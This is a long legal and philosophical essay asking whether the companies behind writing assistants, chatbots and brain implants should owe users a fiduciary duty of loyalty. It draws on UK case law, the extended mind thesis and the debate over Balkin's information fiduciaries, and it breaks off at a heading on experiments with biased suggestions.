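# What loyalty AI systems should owe to users when they are built into the users' thinking

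## What a duty of loyalty is, and when a tool becomes part of a person's thinking

Some AI systems now take part in how a person thinks, speaks or acts. People reason and write with chatbots, wear headsets that read brain signals and, in a small number of cases, speak through implants that turn attempted speech into words. The interests of the company that makes or runs such a system (the provider) can differ from those of the person whose thinking it takes part in (the user). The duty of loyalty is a long-established legal obligation to put such interests aside. A person or firm that owes this duty is a fiduciary, meaning that it holds power over someone else's interests and must by law use that power for their benefit.

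Suppose a woman is writing to her sister about their mother's birthday. She types "we could take her to", and her writing assistant suggests a restaurant chain that has paid the provider to be among the suggestions. She had no restaurant in mind and the name looks fine, so she accepts it with one keystroke, and ten minutes later the sisters have booked a table. Nobody lied to her, and the food may be good. She would probably describe the restaurant as her own idea, and it would be hard to prove her wrong. But she did not know that the provider had a financial interest in how she finished her sentence.

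### Who counts as a fiduciary

The standard example of a fiduciary is a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. Judges have extended the trustee's obligations by analogy to company directors, business partners, solicitors and many kinds of agent. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for firms whose software must meet fiduciary duties, Benthall and Shekman (2023) add doctors and investment advisers, but warn that the law varies between countries.

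One explanation of why roles such as doctor and lawyer carry a special duty of loyalty is entrustment. A patient entrusts her body, and a client his money, to someone who knows far more than they do and could do them great harm. Another explanation comes from economists of law. A client could rely on an ordinary contract if she could write down in advance everything she wanted from her lawyer and then monitor his work. But the full contract would cost too much to write, and she lacks the expertise to monitor him. The duty of loyalty fills this gap with a general standard, which a court can apply afterwards to conduct the client could not supervise.

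Both accounts fit the writing assistant fairly well. The woman cannot see why it suggested the restaurant's name, and no contract could specify how every sentence she writes should end.

A relationship can fit this rationale without creating a fiduciary duty. In August 2025 the UK's highest court restated what makes someone a fiduciary in a group of cases about car loans, *Hopcraft v Close Bros Ltd* (Incorporated Council of Law Reporting, 2025). The judges rejected the argument that power on one side and dependence on the other are enough. They agreed with a Canadian decision, *Galambos v Perez* (2009), that the fiduciary must have undertaken, expressly or by implication, to act in the other's interests. On their account, vulnerability is a consequence of that undertaking, not its cause. The test is objective, so a firm can take on the duty without having thought about it. But the judges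 were slow to find such undertakings in ordinary trade. They gave the example of a wine waiter, who helps a diner choose a bottle to go with the meal but still works for the restaurant.

This makes it less likely that courts will simply find that AI providers are already fiduciaries. A provider that sells sponsored suggestions looks much more like the waiter than like a trustee. One difference is that the judges had in mind a seller whose financial interest is known or apparent to the customer, while the woman with the writing assistant had no idea that anyone was selling her anything. If the provider had also advertised the product as working only for her, a court might find an implied undertaking, but it would be unwise to count on that.

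Legislation is a surer way to establish a duty of loyalty. The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 covers firms that pass data between individuals and companies, and Benthall and Shekman note that its recitals refer to a fiduciary duty to the individuals. In the United States, several bills have drawn on scholarship that includes Jack Balkin's proposal to treat companies that hold personal data as "information fiduciaries."

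### What the duty forbids, and what happens to the money

A fiduciary may not put itself in a situation where its own interest could conflict with its duty, and it may not profit from its position. English lawyers call these the no-conflict and no-profit rules. A fiduciary can break either rule without causing harm. The rules are meant to remove temptation, on the theory that people with a stake in an outcome cannot be relied on to notice when that stake has swayed them.

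A fiduciary may keep a profit or act despite a conflict only with the other person's informed consent, given after the fiduciary has disclosed all the material facts. The duty therefore restricts business less than it first seems to. A trustee may take a fee that the trust authorises, and a loyal provider could charge for a subscription. The provider could also serve millions of users whose interests clash, much as the trustee of a family trust must choose between beneficiaries, provided it had no stake of its own in the choice.

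A fiduciary who breaks the rules usually has to give up the profit. The leading recent example is another decision of the UK Supreme Court, from March 2025. Three men were responsible for pursuing a contract for the firm they served, to recover a dead Georgian billionaire's assets for his family, but they took the work for themselves. According to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), they earned around $170m from it and had to hand that over, less a 25% allowance for their work. They wanted the court to exempt any profit they would have made without the breach. The Cambridge case note *Accounting for Profits* (2025) explains that the court refused, and that the majority's reason was practical. A fiduciary who can keep the money by telling a persuasive story about what would have happened has less reason to be open and ask for consent. The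 note is more critical of the 25% allowance, because the judges gave little guidance on it. A future defendant can therefore predict having to give up the profit, but not how much of it a judge might let them keep.

Surrender of profits matters a great deal when the harm is to someone's thinking. If the woman sued for compensation, she would have to prove what she would have written without the suggestion and that the other restaurant would have been better or cheaper. She could prove neither. But the chain's payment is in the provider's accounts, and a court could order the provider to surrender it without having to reconstruct her state of mind.

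The chain itself is harder to hold liable. Under the fiduciary rules alone, someone who secretly pays a fiduciary is liable only if they acted dishonestly, and then only for their own gains or for a loss the victim can prove. English law also has a separate civil claim for bribery, which lets the victim recover the amount of the secret payment from whoever paid it. The judges in *Hopcraft* kept that claim but limited it to cases where the recipient was a fiduciary. The advertiser's liability, like the provider's, therefore depends on whether the provider is a fiduciary.

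Informed consent is the weak point in a duty of loyalty, because online consent usually means a click on terms that hardly anyone reads. Benthall and Shekman add that the problem can arise without bad intentions, because a system trained to maximise clicks on advertisements can learn to present choices in a way that draws uninformed consent from users. A fiduciary standard requires disclosure of all the material facts, and a vague notice that payments may occur does not meet it. It is unclear how a provider could make that disclosure while the user is typing.

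### One commission under five kinds of rule

The car loan cases show what loyalty adds to more familiar duties, because the judges had to assess one hidden payment under several bodies of law. Mr Johnson, a factory supervisor buying his first car, chose a second-hand Suzuki for £6,499. The dealer arranged his loan, and the lender, FirstRand, paid the dealer £1,650.95 for the introduction. Johnson had signed, without reading it, a document stating that the dealer "may receive a commission" and that it offered loans from a panel of lenders. The document did not mention the amount, or that the dealer had to offer all its loan business to FirstRand first.

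The UK Supreme Court's official summary of its decision, *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), records that the judges found the dealer owed Johnson no duty of loyalty. Everyone in the transaction was visibly looking after their own interests, and offering to find a good loan did not commit the dealer to act selflessly. Under a duty of loyalty, the dealer could not have defended the commission. The disclosure left out material facts, so Johnson could not have given informed consent, and the dealer would have owed him the money even if he had lost nothing.

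A duty of care, which requires reasonable competence and diligence, would have required the dealer to arrange a sensible loan. The interest rate was 8%, the lowest the lender let the dealer set. A dealer could competently obtain exactly this loan and still be disloyal throughout. A duty of confidentiality would apply only if the dealer had leaked or misused the details of Johnson's job and income, and taking a commission involves neither. Contract law offers Johnson little help, given what he signed.

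Johnson won on his remaining ground, consumer protection. The Consumer Credit Act 1974 lets a court reopen a loan if the relationship between lender and borrower was unfair. The judges considered the size of the commission, which was 55% of everything Johnson paid for credit, and the misleading statement about a panel of lenders. They gave little weight to his failure to read the papers because he was an inexperienced buyer. They ordered FirstRand to pay him the commission with interest. He received roughly what he would have under a duty of loyalty, but the result was less certain under the Act, because the judges said explicitly that an undisclosed commission will not always make a relationship unfair.

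Similarly, only a duty of loyalty rules out the restaurant suggestion because it is paid for. If the restaurant is decent, the provider has taken care, and if the message stayed private, it has kept confidences. Its terms probably mention commercial partners. Consumer law might or might not help, depending on the statute and on how a judge weighs the facts.

### Otto's notebook

So far the writing assistant has been a service, like the dealer's or the waiter's. On one view in philosophy, it might be something closer to the user. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull.

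Clark and Chalmers began with the computer game Tetris, in which a player judges whether a falling shape will fit a gap. Turning the shape in the mind takes about a second. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, and players do this partly to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers asked why turning the shape mentally should count as thinking when turning it on the screen does not. They answered that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking had it happened inside, then it is part of the thinking. Later writers call this the parity principle. *Extended active inference* quotes Clark describing it as a way of escaping "biochauvinistic prejudices", by which he means the assumption that only biological tissue can do mental work.

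Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the museum's address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street. Inga hears of the same exhibition, remembers the address, and goes too. Most people would say Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, if the notebook had listed 51st Street, Otto would have believed that instead and gone to the wrong place, even with nothing different inside his head.

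"The Extended Mind" does not count every reference book as part of a person's thinking. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and automatically endorses what he reads. The paper also considers a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information earlier and wrote it down for that reason, but leaves open whether belief requires it.

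A chatbot meets some of these conditions better than others. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several counts, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. A heavy chatbot user today fits that exception quite well. The comparison fails on the fourth condition, because Otto wrote his own notebook, whereas a chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the concept of "generative midtended cognition" for this situation. They place it between work that a person directs entirely from within and work that outside processes help to make.

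Clark has since returned to AI, but to different questions. In *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, Clark (2024) compared chatbots with current theories of how the brain works. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a language model to a searchable store of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether the model and store together made an extended thinker. They concluded that they did not, but this finding doesn't settle whether a language model can become part of its user's thinking.

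Many philosophers never accepted the argument about Otto. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, both sides agree that tools and surroundings shape thought, and they disagree only about whether the tools are literally parts of anyone's mind. Coffee affects how a person reasons all morning, but nobody considers it part of the reasoning. Similarly, a critic can say that Otto reads his notebook and then forms a belief, as anyone does after reading a street sign. Clark and Chalmers replied that because the notebook is always there, mentioning it as an extra step in explaining what Otto does is as pointless as mentioning Inga's memory every time she acts. That is a reasonable point about explanation, but whether it shows anything about where Otto's mind ends remains an open question.

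A legal duty of loyalty may not depend on whether a tool is part of the user's mind, since trustees owe loyalty to beneficiaries without being part of theirs. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, observe that a person's ability to act depends on such tools either way. They describe a taxi driver who has learned the city through a navigation app and no longer questions its directions. Without the app, she can barely find her way. If the app's maker began to route her past businesses that paid for the traffic, she would be equally badly off whether the app was part of her mind or only a powerful influence on it. She relies on directions she cannot readily check, as in the economists' account of fiduciary law.

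The extended mind theory can even obscure the need for a duty of loyalty. Only Otto writes in his notebook, but a chatbot has an owner who can change it overnight. Anyone who thinks of the user and the chatbot as one mind may lose sight of that owner, whose separate interest is the whole reason for the duty. The theory could still help explain how serious a betrayal is. Clark and Chalmers end by suggesting that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If so, a provider that tampers with a tool of this kind does something closer to assault than to breaking a promise.

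None of this overcomes *Galambos* and *Hopcraft*. On the present English authorities, dependence and the inability to check do not create a duty of loyalty on their own. They are good reasons for a legislature to impose one, and perhaps for a judge to read a provider's promises generously.

### Tight coupling

Otto endorses his notebook's entries automatically, so he could believe one that someone had tampered with, a risk that Clark and Chalmers raise only in passing. The better a tool fits their conditions, the less its user checks it. For a duty of loyalty, the useful measure is therefore how much chance the user has to check a system's output before it takes effect. A system is tightly coupled to its user when its output enters the user's thought or action before they can readily check it.

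| System | What it takes in | What it gives back | The user's chance to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Words the user chose to enter | Text on a screen or speech | Before acting on it, if the user stops to think |
| Wearable sensor | Signals from the brain or body | A score, a warning or a command to a device | The user can doubt a score but has little to compare it with |
| Implant that reads | Neural signals from inside the head | Words or movements made in the user's name | Often only once other people have heard or seen the result |
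| Implant that also stimulates | Neural signals from inside the head | Electrical stimulation of the nervous system | The stimulation may alter the state of mind the user would check with |

Chatbots come first because text can wait. A user can read an answer twice, ask someone else, or ignore it.

Wearable sensors collect data that the user did not compose. Most use electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the small electrical discharges of many neurons firing together. Others track how light reflects or how much oxygen the brain consumes. In *The Battle for Your Brain*, a 2024 interview in Judicature, the Duke law professor Nita Farahany said that EEG had long suffered from noise, since a blink or a nod also registers on the sensors, and that better algorithms had eased the problem. She judged consumer devices very reliable for states such as fatigue and relaxation, but weaker at recovering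 words or images. A person whose headband shows that she is losing focus has no other reading of her brain to check it against. Telakivi and colleagues imagine a device more closely integrated with its user's thinking. A young athlete with ADHD wears a smartwatch that detects the bodily signs of an anxiety attack and buzzes with a reminder to calm down, and over time he comes to act on the buzz routinely.

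A brain-computer interface, or BCI, measures brain activity and turns it into commands, text or speech. Some BCIs are wearable, but implants are more closely integrated with the user. Software called a decoder estimates what the user meant, and because brain signals are ambiguous, it can rely on prediction. Farahany gives the example of the predictive software that Stephen Hawking used, which had learned from his writings. For Hawking, "black" would most likely lead to "hole"; for her, she said, it might lead to the television series "Black Mirror". A user can delete a chatbot's bad guess, but if a speech implant says one aloud in the user's own voice, the listener hears it before the user can correct it.

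Some implants both read and stimulate the nervous system. Engineers call an implant closed-loop if it adjusts its stimulation according to what it reads. Users may be unable to check the effect of such a device, because they would have to judge it with the same brain the device has just acted on.

The order is rough, and it ranks typical uses rather than products. A writing assistant that finishes a sentence at one keystroke, for example, is more tightly coupled than a headband that records sleep and shows a chart in the morning. But throughout the order, tighter coupling means that consent has to come earlier, until the user is agreeing on the day of purchase or before surgery to outputs that nobody can yet list. This is another case of the economists' incomplete contract, and here even a careful and well-advised user could not complete it.

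As of late 2026, the most tightly integrated devices remain uncommon, but they are spreading. Alexander's *Have brain-computer interfaces finally arrived?* reported in June 2026 that growing numbers of people live with long-term implants, and that devices able to record and stimulate are increasingly leaving the laboratory for trials in everyday settings, with investors' backing. Regulators have made decisions on particular implants, including Neuralink's and the Chinese device NEO. Wearables reach people more easily because they don't require surgery. In 2024, Farahany found brain sensors in headbands, hard hats and baseball caps, some of which employers used to track workers' fatigue and attention. She expected earbuds, headphones and watches to follow.

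## The proposal to make data companies information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, has made the most influential case for a law requiring technology companies to be loyal to their users. He began making it in 2014 with search engines and social networks in mind, and most of the debate since has been about Facebook. A proposed statute for neural data and claims that chatbots are fiduciaries build on the same idea and face many of the same objections.

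### From doctors to search engines

Balkin (2014), in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*, extended the familiar idea of a fiduciary from people who look after money to people who look after information. He used the term "information fiduciaries" for professionals such as doctors, lawyers and accountants, who look after the private facts their clients tell them. If a lawyer uses a client's secret against the client, the client can sue, even if no contract between them mentions secrets.

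He then asked whether the companies behind online services resemble these professionals closely enough to owe similar duties. Doctors encourage trust from patients who cannot monitor them. In the abstract of a longer article, Balkin (2015) argued that many online service companies are in much the same position. They encourage users to trust them while keeping their operations secret, and users would not understand those operations anyway. Because these companies invite trust, he argued, they should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

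An English court would pay most attention to the claim that the company invites trust, because a company's assurances about privacy come closest to the undertaking that *Hopcraft* requires. American courts had not accepted the argument either when Harold Feld, a telecommunications lawyer, wrote about it for the LPE Project, a forum on law and political economy. He said that no court had yet identified an information fiduciary at common law, and he valued the idea mainly as a model for legislation.

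In his 2018 essay *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain*, Balkin argued that users do not get a fair trade when they agree to terms of service and give up their data for a free product. They are barely aware of some of the data they produce, such as how fast they type. Each item looks harmless, but companies learn most by combining items, so users cannot judge what they are giving up. Companies also know a great deal about users while revealing very little about themselves. What they learn from one user helps them predict the behaviour of similar people who have not agreed to anything.

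### What the duties forbid and what they allow

Under the duties of care and confidentiality, a company must keep its users' data secure and may share it only with others who accept the same obligations. Balkin (2020) writes in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* that these duties must "run with the data." The duty of loyalty forbids a company to seek advantage at its users' expense and requires it to avoid creating conflicts of interest that would tempt it to do so. In Balkin's shorthand, companies may not act like con artists, who win people's trust and then betray it for gain.

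Balkin's main example is the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Facebook had let outside researchers and businesses access its users' data. The data scientist Aleksandr Kogan offered a personality quiz, and about 300,000 people logged in to it through Facebook. He obtained their data and their friends' data, covering an estimated 87 million people. Kogan was working for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, which used the data to build psychological profiles for targeting advertisements. Balkin argued that Facebook had broken all three duties by failing to vet its partners properly, giving data to people who owed its users nothing, and letting third parties manipulate those users for profit.

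The duty would also cover experiments. Facebook once manipulated the moods of about 700,000 users without their knowledge. The rules that universities must follow for research on human subjects did not bind Facebook. As an information fiduciary, it would have had to avoid exposing those users to an unreasonable risk of harm.

Targeted advertising would remain legal. Balkin opposed a ban, and said that offering a free service in return for data and advertising does not in itself break the duty. He accepted that this arrangement creates a perpetual conflict of interest, and wanted the law to limit it. In his view, manipulation would break the duty. He defined it as influence that preys on a person's emotional weaknesses and ignorance, benefits the manipulator, and leaves the person worse off.

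This duty is much weaker than a trustee's, which does not depend on harm. The restaurant chain's payment to the writing assistant might pass Balkin's test, because the food was good and the woman was arguably no worse off. Balkin could reply that hiding the payment was itself a betrayal of trust. The provider would answer that everyone knows free services carry advertising, and it is hard to say who would win.

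Balkin's proposal is stricter about consent than most privacy law. He contrasted it with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which relies heavily on users' consent to particular uses of their data. An information fiduciary would owe users good faith whatever its privacy policy said, so the writing assistant's provider could not defend itself by citing a line about commercial partners in its terms.

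### The free speech argument

Balkin had a constitutional reason for choosing the fiduciary form. The First Amendment protects speech, and the US Supreme Court applied it to the sale and use of data in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A company can therefore challenge a privacy law as a restriction on speech.

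Balkin noticed that the First Amendment does not protect a doctor who reveals a patient's secret, though a stranger who hears the same secret in the street may have a constitutional right to publish it. The doctor has a duty to keep it private. If online companies are fiduciaries too, legislatures can regulate how they use what they learn. Balkin saw no reason to limit the principle to professions that existed when the states ratified the amendment in 1791, since many fiduciary roles arose later. *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (Balkin, 2018) applied the reasoning to social media companies.

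David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia and one of the proposal's two best-known critics, called this benefit a "fantasy" in an interview with Andy Fitch. He pointed to *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate, less protected category. He added that even the cases most helpful to Balkin involve a close personal relationship, which Facebook does not have with its billions of users.

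Later litigation gives Pozen some support. According to DWT (2026), a law firm, courts have consistently rejected laws that impose design rules or a duty of care on companies that carry other people's speech. The firm brought many of those lawsuits, so it has an interest in describing the trend that way. A rule against exploiting confidential data is also easier to defend than a rule about which posts people see. Still, a legislature could not safely assume that courts would uphold its statute because it used the word "fiduciary."

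By 2020, Balkin was proposing another way to make data companies fiduciaries. American law shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. He argued that the Constitution does not require all of this immunity, so the government can treat it as a subsidy and attach conditions. Companies that wanted the immunity would have to accept fiduciary duties, let other loyal services connect to theirs, and let regulators inspect their algorithms.

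### A stricter version of loyalty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy scholars, thought that advocates of loyalty had said too little about what it would require. They begin by choosing between two kinds of loyalty. A lawyer is loyal by following a client's instructions, even foolish ones. The trustee of a teenager's inheritance may be loyal by refusing to spend it on a sports car the teenager wants. Richards and Hartzog generally prefer the trustee's kind for data companies, because users seldom know enough to give meaningful instructions, and a company can design its screens to get the instructions it wants. They admit this is somewhat paternalistic.

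The proposal limits paternalism by tying a company's duty to what the user has exposed to it. A dating app would have to serve its users' interests in the relationships they look for and the data they hand over, but it would have no duty to make sure they brush their teeth. A navigation app that sent a driver on a longer route to please an advertiser would still be disloyal.

They argue that the duty arises when a company has invited trust, the user has become vulnerable by exposing herself to it, the company controls her online experience and her data, and she has in fact trusted it. They count padlock icons and promises to take privacy seriously as invitations, so most apps and websites would qualify. The strongest obligations would fall on the companies with the most power over people, including Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook, and could also fall on companies that use AI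 to make significant decisions about their users. Courts could also impose the duty on other firms in particular cases.

The central rule would forbid companies from designing products or processing data in ways that conflict with users' best interests. Users could not waive it by clicking a button. Richards and Hartzog make this rule stricter than the one for trustees because they have little trust in consent given online.

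They would also let the law presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company justifies them to a regulator, a review board or a court. The court could borrow the "entire fairness" test from company law, which weighs the costs and benefits to each side and the imbalance of power between them, and the company would bear the burden of proof. Paid suggestions inside a user's sentence would be an obvious candidate for this presumption. The writing assistant's provider would then have to show that selling the suggestion was fair to the woman who accepted it.

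More specific rules would support the general duty. One would limit how much data a company may collect and how long it may keep it, since a company cannot exploit data it does not have. Another would extend to data companies the ban on "abusive" practices in American consumer finance law, which stops firms from taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's reasonable reliance on them or lack of understanding. Companies would also have to disclose, without being asked, facts they would rather hide, and contractually bind anyone who received the data to the same terms.

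Richards and Hartzog also expect a duty of loyalty to make it easier for users to bring privacy claims in United States federal courts. These courts hear a claim only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury, and privacy claims often fail because the harm is intangible. English and American courts have treated disloyalty as a wrong in itself for centuries, so a user might get a hearing without proving that she lost money or suffered distress. But a judge could still decide that a website's disloyalty is too unlike a trustee's for the old cases to apply.

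### Attempts to write loyalty into law

The main attempt in the US Congress is the Data Care Act. Fifteen Democratic senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii introduced it towards the end of the 2017–2018 Congress, according to the legal news service PubKGroup. Pozen, in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, wrote that it would write Balkin's scholarship into federal law. Schatz has since reintroduced it, once with 16 other senators, according to Security Magazine. Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3570* lists 13 sponsors, none of them Republican, for the current version, which dates from 18 December 2025. The bill was still in committee at the start of September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 3570 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

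The bill would impose duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online service providers. According to a summary on Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, the duty of loyalty would bar providers from using data to harm users or gain an unfair advantage over them. The limit on gaining an advantage is less strict than the no-profit rule because it covers only unfair advantages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would write detailed rules and enforce them alongside the states. Companies could not use contracts to escape the duties.

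The bill would probably cover some devices that read the brain. Congress Docket describes a provider as any business that collects data linked to a user over the internet or another digital network, and it lists biometric and health data as sensitive. A company whose headset sends recordings to its servers seems to fit this description, but one whose implant processes all its data inside the body might not.

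The states have mostly taken a different approach. The New York Privacy Act, a 2019 bill, would have imposed fiduciary duties, but the legislature did not pass it. *Data Controllers as Data Fiduciaries*, an article in the University of Colorado Law Review, describes most enacted state privacy laws as friendly to business, with exceptions for targeted advertising and no right for individuals to sue. In June 2026 a House committee held a hearing on a Republican-led federal bill that would extend the approach of nearly two dozen such laws, and opponents called the bill weak, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

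Massachusetts may adopt part of what Richards and Hartzog want without using the language of loyalty. GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026) reported that the state's House had approved a bill that month to stop companies from collecting more data than their products need, and that the next step was to reconcile it with other proposals.

The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, imposes a duty to act in people's best interests, but only on data intermediaries that help them exercise their rights over data. That duty includes explaining how a company intends to use the data before people consent. The Act also comes close to the no-conflict rule by barring intermediaries from using the data for their own purposes and requiring them to run the service through a separate legal entity.

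However, the Act does not impose this duty on a company that simply collects data from its own users, as Facebook and the makers of most chatbots and headsets do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the rules into another statute, the Data Act, and making them voluntary for intermediaries.

### Directors who already serve shareholders

Khan and Pozen (2019) made the most thorough critique of Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They agreed with Balkin that the large platforms needed regulating, but doubted that fiduciary law was the way to do it. Lina Khan later chaired the FTC, the agency that would enforce the Data Care Act.

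Khan and Pozen first argued that a new duty to users would leave company directors with divided loyalties. Facebook had incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and a Delaware court had written that directors must "treat stockholder welfare as the only end." The interests of Facebook's users often conflict with those of its shareholders. Khan and Pozen thought directors would put shareholders first unless a law clearly ranked users above them.

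Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* that critics of the proposal had confused two fiduciaries. The company would owe loyalty to users, while its directors would still owe loyalty to shareholders. This arrangement is common in finance. BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its clients at the end of 2020, owes fiduciary duties to those clients, while its directors owe theirs to BlackRock's shareholders, and nobody in the industry has suggested that this allows BlackRock to neglect its clients.

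The duties to users and to shareholders do not conflict, because Delaware law requires directors to pursue profit within the law. Tuch noted that directors who deliberately make a company break its obligations can be personally liable, even if the breach was profitable. If users had a legal right to loyalty, directors would therefore have a reason under company law to respect it. Balkin also said in 2020 that his model was fully consistent with duties to shareholders. However, Khan and Pozen had earlier reported, based on conversations with him, that he assumed those duties would need significant limits.

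Tuch's legal argument is stronger. A Delaware court's 2024 opinion in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* discusses how directors' duties attach to the particular firm they serve, but those duties do not excuse the firm from its obligations to anyone else. The objection still raises a practical worry. If a duty to users is open to several readings, directors can lawfully choose the most profitable one, so users' protection depends on how precisely the legislature writes the duty.

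### Profits that depend on the conflict

Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook could not be loyal to its users without giving up its business. Only advertisers pay it, so it has little financial reason to put users first, and Balkin had ruled out abolishing targeted advertising. Khan and Pozen thought the comparison with doctors failed because a doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to treat her, while a social network can carry messages without tracking people across the internet. In their view, Facebook has chosen to require the data in exchange for its service. They cited surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it classified their interests and traits, which makes it hard to believe that users gave informed consent.

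Tuch answered that a strong temptation to exploit someone is a reason for fiduciary duties, and that financial firms operate under them despite such temptations. He added that if strict duties forced Facebook to change its business or give up some income, that might be a good result that Khan and Pozen ought to welcome. He conceded that supporters of the model needed to be more specific about how strict the duties would be. Balkin wrote in 2020 that the model would transform existing businesses, which sounds more demanding than his position in 2018.

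This shows that a legislature could impose loyalty on Facebook, but not that the duty Balkin proposes would amount to loyalty. Banks and asset managers also have conflicts of interest, but their clients usually pay them and can see that they are paying. A company that earns all its income by selling access to its users has a conflict in every transaction, and a rule that permits the sale and forbids only manipulation leaves that conflict in place. Khan and Pozen's criticism on this point holds against Balkin's 2018 proposal, though less so against Richards and Hartzog's.

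### Vagueness

A company told to be loyal might reasonably ask what it has to stop doing. Khan and Pozen complained that the theory was ambiguous, and Pozen told Fitch that laws against unfair and deceptive practices already cover con artists. Daniel Solove, who had suggested fiduciary duties for data companies a decade before Balkin, replied on his TeachPrivacy blog that Khan and Pozen had taken the idea too literally. He wanted to adapt concepts from fiduciary law, not apply it directly. That may be a fair account of his aims, but it gives companies even less idea of what to expect.

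Balkin saw the flexibility as an advantage, because a duty that doesn't name a technology can adapt to new ones. Richards and Hartzog compared loyalty with negligence, a standard that was once just as open-ended and became clearer as judges decided cases. They added that a precise rule encourages companies to do as much as it allows.

The older fiduciary rules are less vague than either side suggests. In the *Rukhadze* case, only the size of the allowance was hard to predict. Loyalty becomes vague when its supporters soften the rule to let advertising continue, because someone then has to decide which profits are acceptable. A legislature that wanted certainty could restore the strict rule for particular kinds of payment.

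### Whether loyalty would crowd out other reforms

Khan and Pozen traced many of the harms to Facebook's business model and market dominance. Their broadest worry was that a fiduciary law would let legislators feel they had dealt with the problem. Balkin and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain had proposed exempting companies that accepted fiduciary duties from various state privacy laws. Pozen told Fitch that this was a bad deal for the public, and that Mark Zuckerberg's interest in the idea should give pause to anyone who hoped to break up Facebook. He preferred to think of large platforms as infrastructure and of the data they accumulate as pollution. Regulators could then limit the lines of business a platform may enter, tax data collection, or make companies liable for data "spills."

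Balkin replied that loyalty was never meant to replace competition law, and that reformers should pursue both. He had argued in 2018 that users would still need protection even if there were twelve Facebooks, since all twelve might exploit their data. Tuch took no position on which reform was best and wanted to keep all of them available.

Balkin is right that the reforms are compatible, but that does not refute Khan and Pozen's prediction about what politicians would do. Since Congress has not passed the Data Care Act, nobody can say whether it would have reduced support for stronger measures. The exemption from state law is a more concrete danger, and a legislature can avoid it by leaving the exemption out.

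### When the user pays for the device

Khan and Pozen were writing about a free service that sells advertising. Several of their points are weaker for an implant that a patient, hospital or insurer pays for. The maker can earn money without selling access to the user, and it needs her data because a decoder cannot work without neural signals. The people who fit and adjust the device apply specialist knowledge to one person at a time, as Khan and Pozen said doctors do and Facebook does not. That closer relationship should also strengthen Balkin's First Amendment argument. His later bargain would help less, since an implant maker has little use for immunity from lawsuits over what strangers post.

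Charging users does not remove a company's conflict of interest. Balkin pointed out that a social network may still collect and sell the data of people who pay to avoid advertisements. An implant maker could sell recordings or use them to develop other products, and an insurer that pays for the implant may care more about its price than about how well it serves the user. But a maker with paying customers cannot plausibly say that loyalty would destroy its only source of income. A legislature could hold such a maker to the strict rule for trustees and make it surrender any secret payment from a third party.

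The shareholder objection remains legally weak, but Tuch's comparison with asset managers is less reassuring for implants. A person cannot move an implant to another company the way an investor who loses confidence in one manager can usually move her money to another. If the product stops making money, directors acting for shareholders may lawfully abandon it unless some law obliges the company to keep supporting its users. Even then, the obligation may be of little use if the company has run out of money.

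Vagueness becomes a more serious problem when a device speaks on someone's behalf. Richards and Hartzog's best-interests standard works tolerably well for privacy settings, but it is a poor guide here. If a woman wants to swear at her brother, a loyal implant should let her, whether or not it is good for her. The lawyer's kind of loyalty, following instructions, fits better, but the decoder has to infer the instructions from ambiguous signals. Balkin's test of manipulation is also hard to apply, because it depends on whether the company's influence left the user worse off. With a tightly coupled device, there may be no way to know what she would otherwise have said or done.

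The argument about structural reform also changes for implants. Breaking up dominant firms has little relevance to a product with so few users, but being tied to one supplier matters far more when switching means surgery. Pozen wanted interoperability rules, which require one company's product to work with another's, so that people could leave unhealthy platforms. Balkin included a version in his 2020 bargain. Such a rule could let a second company maintain an implant if the first company failed. A duty of loyalty alone does not provide this, because a company can serve its users faithfully for years and still be the only one able to keep their implants working.

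## Chatbots and writing assistants that people think with

More people think with chatbots and writing assistants than with any brain device, and they can usually read the output before acting on it. If users could also spot a biased assistant and discount its suggestions, they would have little need for a duty of loyalty. Several experiments have tested whether users can do this.

### Experiments with biased suggestions

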